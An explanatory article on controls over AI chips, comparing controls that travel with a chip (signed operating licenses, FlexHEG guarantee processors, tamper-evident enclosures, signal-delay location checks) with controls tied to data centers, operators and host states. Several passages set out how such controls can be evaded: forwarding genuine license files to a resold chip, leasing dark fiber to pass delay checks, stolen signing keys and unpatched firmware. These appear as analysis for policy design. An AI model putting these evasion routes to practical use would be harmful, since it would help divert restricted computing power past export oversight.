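# Controls that travel with an AI chip versus controls tied to a facility

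## Where a control on an AI chip can be attached

AI chips, also called accelerators or data-center GPUs, are processors built to train or run large AI models. The companies that run data centers, called operators, install thousands of these chips and often rent out their computing power to remote customers. Governments that want to influence who develops advanced AI have tended to start by controlling the chips. Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical controls: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the hardware, and computing work can be counted. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

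A rule about who may use an AI chip, where, and for what purpose needs a control to enforce it after the chip is sold. That control can be attached to the chip itself, or to the data center, the operator, or the host state (the country where the chip is installed). The choice matters because a chip can change owners, cross a border, or be used remotely from another continent, and a control that still works after one of these changes may fail after another.

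### From the designer to the paying customer

Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that follows, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements. Chips are easiest to count at this stage because every new one passes through a handful of factories.

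*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps Nvidia's sales channels. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mount the chips in complete machines. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely deal with end customers. They supply a scattered network of smaller resellers around the world, which supply the operators.

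Each seller on this route knows its own buyer but may know little about the next one. Shipping companies and warehouses hold records of individual movements. The US government receives quantities and named end users on license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative shipments, not the chips in a given data center today. Ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centers in a government program for validated end users must keep them and report twice a year.

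The operator sees the most. It knows which machines are in its racks, and Ansari observes that cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, largely for billing. But the operator may not know who is behind a customer's account. The customer sees only computing power and perhaps the name of the chip model.

Outsiders can partly reconstruct who owns AI chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten, using a public database, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, the researchers attribute 1.12 million to China in general and the rest to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Chips are harder to locate, and the same database identifies the facilities for only 15 percent of them, though its compilers looked only for large sites.

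The last user of an AI chip can be several steps removed from its first seller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server builder, and the servers went to a company in Jakarta. INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, then gained remote access to about 2,300 of the chips, none of which entered China. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal at the time.

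### What US export controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It defines the controlled AI chips by their performance. A companion entry in the rules covers the computers and assemblies that contain these chips, so a chip is still controlled after it is mounted in a server (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025).

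Sellers can export a controlled chip, but for some destinations and buyers they must first obtain an export license, the government's permission to ship an item to a named destination or user. Exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo require a license, as do exports to some further groups of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, because of the risk of diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Sales to buyers headquartered in China or another embargoed country require a license wherever the buyer is located, and so do sales to their foreign subsidiaries, as BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing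 Items* (2026). In January 2026, BIS moved license applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS enforces these controls with a relatively small budget and outdated technology. They doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough, so they favor checks that exporters or private auditors could carry out alongside the agency.

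### How far the law reaches after a sale

American export rules still apply, at least on paper, to a chip that a foreign company has bought. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice, states that "the law follows the goods". The rules cover re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside one foreign country. If a distributor in the United Arab Emirates passes an American item on to Iran, the distributor and the original exporter could both be liable.

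The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, software or production equipment. For advanced AI chips, the rules on foreign-made goods apply worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its November rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A chip can therefore be under US jurisdiction all the way from a factory in Taiwan to a server builder in Asia to an operator in the Gulf, even if it never enters the United States.

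Liability is narrower than jurisdiction, because Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that suspicious signs in a transaction, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to inquire, and that a seller may not avoid this duty by choosing not to look. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that enforcement gaps remain among the middlemen.

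The foreign reseller is itself liable. BIS can fine it without going through a foreign court, or cut it off from American goods. The Justice Department can seek prison terms of up to 20 years, but must first get custody of the defendant. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate and its Singapore affiliate agreed to pay $300 million over unlicensed sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

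All of these powers depend on somebody discovering the violation, and none of them acts on the goods themselves. For example, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS determined that 184 aircraft were in violation of its controls, published a list of them and made it an offense to service them without authorization. This puts pressure on mechanics, airports and parts suppliers, but it does not physically prevent the aircraft from flying.

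The same gap exists for chips. Ansari argues that export controls assume someone can check who is using a chip, and for what, after it is sold, detect diversion through third countries, and keep barred companies from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud, but that the controls supply none of these abilities. The legal duty was in force throughout 2024 and 2025. For that period, Epoch AI, a research group, compiled allegations of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s.

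### Chip-bound and facility-bound controls

A chip-bound control has its enforcement mechanism in the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, so it goes wherever the chip goes. One proposed example is an operating license, a digitally signed permission that a chip needs to run at full speed and that expires after a set time or amount of work. If an owner in Jakarta sells the chip to a buyer in Shenzhen, the chip still needs a license.

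A facility-bound control works through a particular data center, its operator or its host state. For example, one condition of the January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, is that the company receiving the chips must screen its remote users and keep unauthorized parties out. The control depends on the company's promise and does not modify the chips. If the company sells them, its promise does not bind the buyer, so somebody would have to obtain a new one.

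A control is chip-bound or facility-bound depending on where its working part sits. Every AI chip carries a serial number, but inspecting serial numbers is facility-bound because an inspector has to enter the building to read them. A power meter on a rack is also facility-bound, however sophisticated its electronics. In delay-based location verification, trusted servers elsewhere time a chip's signed reply to estimate how far away the chip can be. This control is chip-bound because the reply comes from the chip and the check can be repeated wherever the chip is next connected. A chip-bound control can still depend on things outside the chip, and whoever runs the building can stop this check by unplugging the network cable.

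American lawmakers have so far treated the two kinds of control largely as alternatives. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, defines a "chip security mechanism" as one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, "or a physical security mechanism". According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists periodic on-site audits and location checks by signal as options, and the Commerce Department could choose just one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds a third option, written assurances from companies, and in November listed the bill among three that might join the annual defense act. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to that act,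 according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If either an audit or a signal check can satisfy the same legal requirement, it matters which one works in a given situation.

### Reporting, restricting and disabling

Controls also differ in what they do once a rule applies. Ansari sorts hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. When comparing chips and facilities, it helps to combine monitoring with verification and split enforcement in two, which gives three possible effects.

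A control that reports gives somebody information, such as where a chip is, who is using it or what kind of work it is doing. A control that restricts lets the chip keep working, but within limits, such as at a lower speed, with slower links to other chips, or only for approved customers. A control that disables stops the chip from doing useful work.

Both kinds of control can, in principle, report on a chip's use, restrict it or disable the chip. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and on-chip verification for reporting, and caps on a chip's speed and connections for restricting use. An operator can also restrict use by turning a customer away. Hardware kill switches can disable a chip, as can the older method of cutting the power to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as the reliable fallback when monitoring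 leaves doubt, provided the chips are in a supervised facility.

A lot of confusion about chip controls comes from expecting a mechanism to do something it wasn't designed to do. A location check can work perfectly while a smuggled chip keeps running at full speed. Avellar and Grunewald say explicitly that the mechanisms they recommend detect violations, which someone must then investigate and act on. Mistakes do more harm when a control has a stronger effect. A false shutdown can take a hospital's or a bank's computing offline, while a false report wastes an investigator's time.

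### Four events that test a control

Resale is the simplest event. The chip gets a new owner but may not leave its rack. The new owner has made no promises to the supplier, though the law may still impose obligations on the new owner.

An AI chip can cross a border without changing owners, as when a company with sites in two countries moves servers between them. The move changes the host state, and therefore which inspectors can enter the building and which courts can order anything done there.

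In the third event, a new remote customer signs up and starts using the chips from abroad, as INF Tech did in the Jakarta case. Physical controls on shipment don't apply because no chip moves. This is why BIS's November rule requires a license when a data center gives companies headquartered in China remote access to more than a set amount of computing power.

Seizure occurs when a host state, an operator or another party takes physical control of chips against the supplier's terms. The site may look unchanged from outside, but the people a facility-bound control depends on have either left or become the adversary, and whoever holds the chips has the time and privacy to tamper with them.

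Actual cases often combine these events. A smuggler usually resells chips and moves them across a border, and a government that seizes a data center may offer its capacity to new customers. Treating the events separately makes it easier to see which change defeats a control. The entries below are expectations based only on the definitions, to be tested against the evidence.

| Event | What a chip-bound control appears to promise | What a facility-bound control appears to promise |
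|---|---|---|
| Resale | The same limits apply to the new owner | Nothing, unless the new owner accepts the old terms |
| Relocation across a border | The control still works, and a location check exposes the move | An inspector finds the chips missing but cannot tell where they went |
| New remote customer, chips stay put | Little, since neither the chip nor its location has changed | The operator can identify the customer and refuse service |
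| Seizure | The supplier can slow or stop the chips, if the new holder cannot defeat the mechanism | Little once the new holder runs the site |

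## Rules enforced by the chip itself

A control can travel with an AI chip only if others can verify the chip's identity and a new owner cannot replace the software that enforces the control. Chip makers already build parts that do both jobs, because their ordinary customers want security. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how on-chip mechanisms keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Many online games also rely on a security device in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The proposals for AI chips reuse these parts, but the task is harder because the person holding the chip may be the one trying to defeat the control.

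### Identity keys, secure boot and attestation

Each chip is identified by a pair of cryptographic keys. During production, the manufacturer fixes a different private key in each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys. The chip can sign messages with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A signed message therefore shows which chip produced it, whoever owns the chip and wherever it is. A printed serial number cannot reliably identify a chip, because anyone can copy it onto another one.

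Secure boot keeps an owner from running firmware edited to remove a rule. When the chip powers on, its security hardware checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, and it does not let the chip start if the signature is missing or wrong. But firmware from before the rule existed also has a genuine signature, so chips with rollback protection store a minimum version number in a counter that can only increase, and they do not start with anything older.

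Attestation lets someone outside the facility verify that a particular chip is running firmware that contains the rule. The chip generates a report on itself, including its firmware version, and signs the report with its private key. The recipient then checks the signature. The chip's owner can relay the report, because any change to it would invalidate the signature.

Most public analysis of which chips have these features concerns Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, cites an Nvidia product brief that lists secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke signing keys. Ansari, drawing on a 2024 working paper from the research organization RAND, adds remote attestation and identity keys fused into the chip at manufacture. CNAS also found many of the necessary features on AMD and Intel chips.

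These features have limits as a control on the chip's owner. Nvidia built them for cloud computing, where the customer needs protection from other customers and from the cloud company's software. According to the RAND paper, as reported by Ansari, they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. They are also better suited to verifying one chip than a large job. Nvidia's "confidential computing" feature can sign a record of the software and data loaded for a training run, but the early version described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) worked only within a single server. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips spread over many servers.

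### How an operating license works

Secure boot and attestation show that a rule is present. An operating license enforces the rule by requiring the chip to get a fresh signed permission to keep working.

In October 2023, the U.S. Commerce Department asked for comments on technical mechanisms that could support its chip controls. In January 2024, CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip that would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, an up-to-date license. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described a similar scheme the same month and called it "offline licensing". According to Ansari, chips under the RAND scheme would drop to 1 percent of their computing performance when a license expired. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product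 that unlocks features on processors. Three months later, Petrie worked out the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update.

All of these designs use a permission that expires rather than relying on a command to shut down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a "stop" signal, whereas blocking a renewal only makes the chip stop sooner.

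Petrie's design works as follows:

1. The owner sends the issuer, usually a regulator, the identity numbers of its chips and any other information that the issuer requires.
2. If the issuer approves, it writes a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the basic ticks that pace a processor. The issuer signs the file with its private key.
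3. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the file names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible figure.
4. The chip records the license number in secure memory, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it returns an error message and does no computing.

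Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which is roughly a week of continuous work at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip.

Each check in step 3 blocks an easy way around the system. Without the identity number, an owner could run thousands of chips on one license, and without the license number, one chip could run on the same license forever. The scheme is called "offline" because the chips don't need an internet connection. An owner can request licenses by email and carry them to the chips on a storage device, so the scheme also works in data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security.

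The safest place to record used licenses is the one-way memory that holds the minimum firmware version, but Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare there. If every license used one bit, weekly licenses would use about 260 bits in five years. To use fewer bits, the issuer could grant larger allowances less often. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a license made for that number, so it would not need to record used ones. In the basic design, the owner loses any unused part of the current allowance when the chip powers down.

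Owners might also save up licenses in case the issuer later cuts them off. Petrie proposes that the issuer require attestation that the chip has used its earlier licenses before granting more. A meter that counts cycles has a related weakness, since an idle chip keeps its allowance. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to address this, and discuss a secure clock as an alternative meter.

The length of a license is a compromise between the burden on honest owners and the speed of enforcement. If an issuer learns of a diversion the day after granting a three-month license, the chip can keep running for most of that time. Weekly licenses cut the delay to at most a week of running time, but the owner of 100,000 chips must then obtain and install 100,000 new files every week. Software could automate most of that work, but an outage at the issuer would still halt legitimate data centers within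 days.

### FlexHEG and rules that change after the sale

An operating license of this kind can only allow or block the chip from running. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a more ambitious proposal to let a chip enforce detailed rules that authorized parties can rewrite years after the sale. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements. It must not be technically feasible to bypass the check without ruining the chip, even through sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

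Petrie and colleagues developed the idea in a three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Their design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor placed between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. The enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory.

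The guarantee processor can sign a statement about what the AI chip has done, or block work that breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is that no model may take more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. No single chip performs anything close to that many, so the guarantee processors across a large cluster have to combine their counts. Petrie and Aarne propose that every batch of data leaving a chip carry a log listing each chip that contributed to it and how many operations that chip had performed. The receiving guarantee processor would merge this log with its own and keep the highest figure for each chip.

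The log has to list chips separately because a running total would count work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000, the result has taken 3,000 operations. If B then sends it back, a single counter on A would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and show 5,000. With separate entries, A still records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the data that such chips exchange. Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle because it might be the disguised product of an earlier training run. They suggest that auditors inspect this data, or that the system delay it long enough to make hiding work this way impractical.

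Changing a rule means updating the guarantee processor's firmware. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the authorized parties had signed it, for example three out of five, and the designers could require more signatures for a major change than for a small one. To keep owners from ignoring updates they dislike, each operating license can specify the oldest firmware version it will work with, so an owner who skips an update eventually runs out of valid licenses.

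The enclosure is meant to keep the owner from reaching the hardware. One approach embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls and constantly measures its electrical properties, which change if somebody breaks through. The enclosure then erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for this kind of protection. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current models, but they think state attackers could probably defeat even today's best enclosures. AI chips are also harder to enclose than these small devices. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through or around the barrier. Technicians also need to replace failed parts, and an enclosure they can open for repairs is less secure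 than one that stays shut.

For physical security, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of tiny licensing circuits across the chip, each controlling a small but essential function such as routing data. Every circuit would check licenses independently and start from zero at each power-up. To bypass the licensing, an attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The main version of these circuits contains no secret to steal, because checking a license requires only the issuer's public key, while signing an attestation requires a private key.

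In Ansari's comparison, a single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to harden but is a single point of failure. The scattered circuits provide redundancy but have no protective boundary around them. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the defenses that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to add.

### Chips that the control never reaches

Petrie's firmware design is attractive because it could add a control to chips already in use, as long as they have secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory. But someone has to install the update, and Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to do so where they can. Otherwise, BIS could make the update a condition for keeping a presumption of approval on future purchases, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty.

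These incentives work on companies that expect to keep buying chips openly. A company using smuggled chips has no warranty or export approval to lose, and it can keep the old firmware for as long as the chips last. The chips in Epoch AI's tally of alleged diversions are therefore among the least likely to receive the update.

New hardware doesn't require owners' cooperation, but it takes years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using data from Epoch AI, they estimate that a new generation of chips takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the previous one from frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. The second estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slows, older chips stay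 relevant for longer. Chips that are no longer useful for frontier training can also still run existing models or train smaller ones.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that an international system would have to register the older chips and watch for stockpiles of them. It would also have to watch the factories, since a state that can make its own advanced chips can leave the feature out.

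### Tampering, stolen keys and old firmware

Physical tampering is the most discussed weakness of chips that do have the control. Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting will mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware and secure boot already address in principle. Well-funded groups outside government could attack selected chips with commercially available laboratory equipment. States can open and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible even for them.

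Frontier training needs so many chips that a laboratory gains very little towards it by unlocking ten at great expense. Both Petrie and Ansari therefore judge a mechanism by the cost of defeating it on each additional chip. This reasoning fails if unlocking one chip unlocks all the others, as a software flaw or a stolen key might allow. It also fails if a single compromised chip is enough to do harm, for example by revealing the contents of a valuable AI model.

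Chips can also be designed so that tampering leaves visible traces, which is a weaker goal than preventing it. CNAS regards such "tamper-evident" chips as a promising next step after firmware licensing, and possibly sufficient where someone can inspect the hardware from time to time. But a control that travels with the chip then depends on inspection, which is tied to the facility. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), based on a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, lists protection against well-resourced attackers among the problems that still need research.

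Tampering can also happen before the sale. A backdoor added during design or manufacturing could affect an entire production run, and Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique protects sufficiently against this. Random testing offers only partial protection. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who take apart one device in every thousand have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

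Theft of a signing key would be worse than most physical attacks because it works on every chip at once. A thief with the issuer's key could write unlimited licenses. With the manufacturer's firmware key, a thief could produce firmware that passes secure boot and contains no license check, and a dishonest employee might do the same without stealing anything. Petrie recommends requiring signatures from several independent organizations, and his later design adds separate keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not expose all of them. That design also builds the issuer's public key permanently into the circuit, which makes the key hard to tamper with but means that a manufacturer could not replace it after a theft without replacing the chip.

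The rightful holder of a key can also misuse it by denying licenses to companies that have followed the rules. Petrie and Aarne would require several signatures so that no single party could make the licensing decision alone. Petrie and colleagues also discuss a "baseline ruleset", a set of harmless uses that a chip would always allow, even without a license. But if the baseline turned out to contain a loophole, nobody could force owners to accept a correction. If the keys were lost, chips that need licenses would permanently stop working.

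A chip's cryptography can become obsolete while the chip is still in use. Engineers can replace an algorithm in software, but Ansari notes that replacing one built into hardware means replacing the hardware. Petrie's 2025 design therefore puts several kinds of licensing circuit on the same chip, some using algorithms meant to resist quantum computers and some needing no cryptography.

Old firmware remains a problem even with rollback protection, which blocks only versions below the stored minimum. Suppose a manufacturer releases version 5, discovers a flaw that lets owners skip the license check, and fixes it in version 6. A chip that never receives version 6 still has 5 as its minimum, and its owner can exploit the flaw indefinitely. The minimum-version rule in FlexHEG licenses is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the flaw has not disabled the license check.

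### What the issuer has to know before renewing

The mechanism enforces a decision that somebody else makes. In Petrie's scheme, the license issuer bases that decision almost entirely on information from outside the chip. It can ask applicants who they are, where their chips are and what they use them for, and it can stop issuing licenses for chips that a surprise inspection finds missing.

Licensing can fail to catch a diverted chip because licenses can reach the chip by any route. This flexibility is useful to secure data centers, but also to smugglers. A company in Jakarta could buy licensed chips, secretly sell them to a buyer in Shenzhen, keep applying for renewals, and forward the license files to the buyer. Every license would be genuine, and every check on the chip would succeed. The company would have to keep lying to the issuer, which creates evidence and gives the issuer repeated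 chances to catch it. But someone would still have to discover the sale through an inspection, a tip, or a check that uses the timing of the chip's replies to test its location.

A new remote customer is even harder to detect from the chip. INF Tech, for example, remotely used chips in Jakarta. If those chips had needed licenses, attestation would have shown that they were the right chips running the right firmware, and a location check would have placed them in the right country. The issuer could have learned who the customer was only from the operator's records.

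More advanced hardware only partly solves this. A guarantee processor could report how large a training run was, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it could not determine who ultimately benefits from the work. It also could not always identify the work's purpose. For example, looking for weaknesses in a computer system involves the same calculations whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

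Some rules need less outside information. The training cap described earlier, for example, depends mainly on counting operations, which the guarantee processors do themselves. Export controls, however, depend on who the buyer and user are and which country is involved. A chip-bound license enforces an export decision wherever the chip goes, but that decision is based largely on facility-bound information. CNAS likewise says that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns the chips and, where required, inspections to check for tampering.

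### Readiness and lead times

The published estimates depend heavily on how much of the hardware has to change.

| Design | What has to change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Firmware on existing chips | 3 months for a demonstration, 6 for a sturdier version, and deployment within 12 in the best case (Petrie) |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | An addition to existing data centers | 1 to 3 years (Petrie and Aarne) |
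| Hardened security module | New chip designs | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) |
| FlexHEG built into the chip | New chip designs, then replacement of older chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years (Petrie and Aarne) |

Estimates of how long this work would take assume that a manufacturer has committed to it, and several are now old. Petrie wrote in April 2024 that firmware licensing could be in place within a year. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari gives embedded off-switches and FlexHEG the same rating, although Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. Ansari rates attestation that builds on existing commercial features "near-term". AI systems that write and check code may since have shortened the firmware work, but manufacturing new chips and replacing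 old ones would still take time.

Proposed regulatory deadlines show a similar split. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga drafts a rule that would let companies sell more chips to certain countries if the chips had approved security features. Location checks would qualify 60 days after the rule's publication, and features that slow a misused chip, such as a revocable license, would qualify after 10 months. Burga warns that many of the features still need substantial research, and would not rely on any of them for exports to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around them.

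Most of the proposals share that caution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that firmware controls can reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver but cannot completely replace export controls. CNAS recommends starting with firmware licenses as an extra precaution on exports the government already plans to allow to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, and full tamper-proofing would wait for later generations of chips.

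## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A company that secretly sells its licensed chips can keep renewing their licenses because nothing in a license shows where a chip is. A location check could expose such a sale, but most common ways of locating a device are easy to fake. A GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position from satellite signals, and about $200 of equipment is enough to fool one, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. GPS signals are also unreliable indoors, where data centers keep their chips. An owner can manipulate the infrastructure behind methods that use internet addresses or nearby transmitters. IAPS considers these methods adequate for companies that are very worried about being caught, but not for anyone with a stronger incentive to cheat.

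Delay-based location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. The chip's owner has less control over that time, because no signal can travel faster than light.

### The exchange and the bound

The check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, and the private key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip.

1. The landmark server generates a random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
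2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The challenge has to be new each time. If the owner could predict it, the chip could sign the answer in advance, and an ordinary computer next to the landmark server could send that answer at the right moment. Without the signature, a quick reply would show only that some machine was nearby.

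The conversion in step 4 uses this formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to produce the signature. Dividing by two accounts for the signal traveling both ways. Light in ordinary optical fiber travels about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond (ms) of round-trip travel corresponds to at most 100 km of distance.

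Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 ms, after subtracting the processing time. The chip must be within 400 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms, even over a perfectly straight cable with no equipment along the way.

| Location of the chip | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest possible round trip in fiber |
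|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Real replies take longer than these minimums because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. The check can tolerate this extra delay when the forbidden country is far away. A chip in Singapore could take 15 ms to reply and still show that it was not in mainland China.

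An owner can slow a reply by holding it back or routing it indirectly, but cannot make it faster than the minimum, because the challenge has to reach the chip before the chip can sign it. A relay computer in Singapore would not help a smuggler in Shenzhen, since the relay would still have to send the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a congested network. The method works best when the owner has to show that a chip is where it should be. IAPS likewise describes it as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips' approximate location.

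### Choosing the speed and the processing time

The bound depends on two assumptions, and a mistake in either can let a smuggler pass.

The first is the signal speed. Radio links and a newer type of cable called hollow-core fiber carry signals at close to 300,000 km a second, the speed of light in a vacuum. If the server allows for that speed, a 4 ms reply places the chip within 600 km instead of 400, and the minimum reply time from Shenzhen drops from 26 ms to about 17. The check would still distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but with less room for slow networks.

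Both IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald warn about "dark fiber", unused cable that a company can lease for its own traffic. Signals travel at the same speed in dark fiber as in other fiber, but they avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. A system that estimates distance from typical internet delays can therefore place a chip closer than it is. Suppose traffic from Shenzhen normally takes 40 ms to reach Singapore and back, and the system accepts anything under 35 ms as local. A private line that takes 28 ms would pass, but it would fail a test that accepts only replies too fast to have come from Shenzhen over any fiber. The stricter test is safer, but it would reject a larger number of honest owners with poor connections.

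The second assumption is the processing time. Suppose a chip takes between 3 and 8 ms to sign a challenge. The server can safely subtract only 3 ms from the response time, because subtracting 8 would make a chip that signed in 3 ms appear 500 km closer than it was. If the chip took 8 ms, the remaining 5 ms adds 500 km to the bound. This is tolerable over the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen but would make the result useless near a border, so a precise check needs a chip that signs quickly and consistently takes the same time.

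### Neighboring countries

IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between about 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the conditions. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, gives a figure of about 50 miles in its publication *The Chip Security Act*. A signal covers 50 miles and back in about 0.8 ms, so that precision requires a landmark server close to the chip, a direct connection and a signing time that varies very little.

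Signal delay is hard to use near a border, such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is across a narrow strait from Singapore, and the extra distance adds perhaps 0.2 ms to a reply, which ordinary variation in network traffic can easily hide. The 400 km circle in the example above also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia. Adding more landmark servers helps, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles. But an owner can enlarge any of the circles by delaying the reply, so a chip in Johor Bahru can produce the same delays at every server as one in Singapore.

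How much this matters depends on the rule. IAPS thinks a check that a chip is not in a restricted country is worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that locating a chip anywhere in the world still needs work. For a rule against moving chips to China, a landmark server in Singapore can be useful even if signal delay can't distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. But if an export license covers one data center in Singapore and the operator moves the chips to an unapproved one in Johor Bahru, the check may not detect the move.

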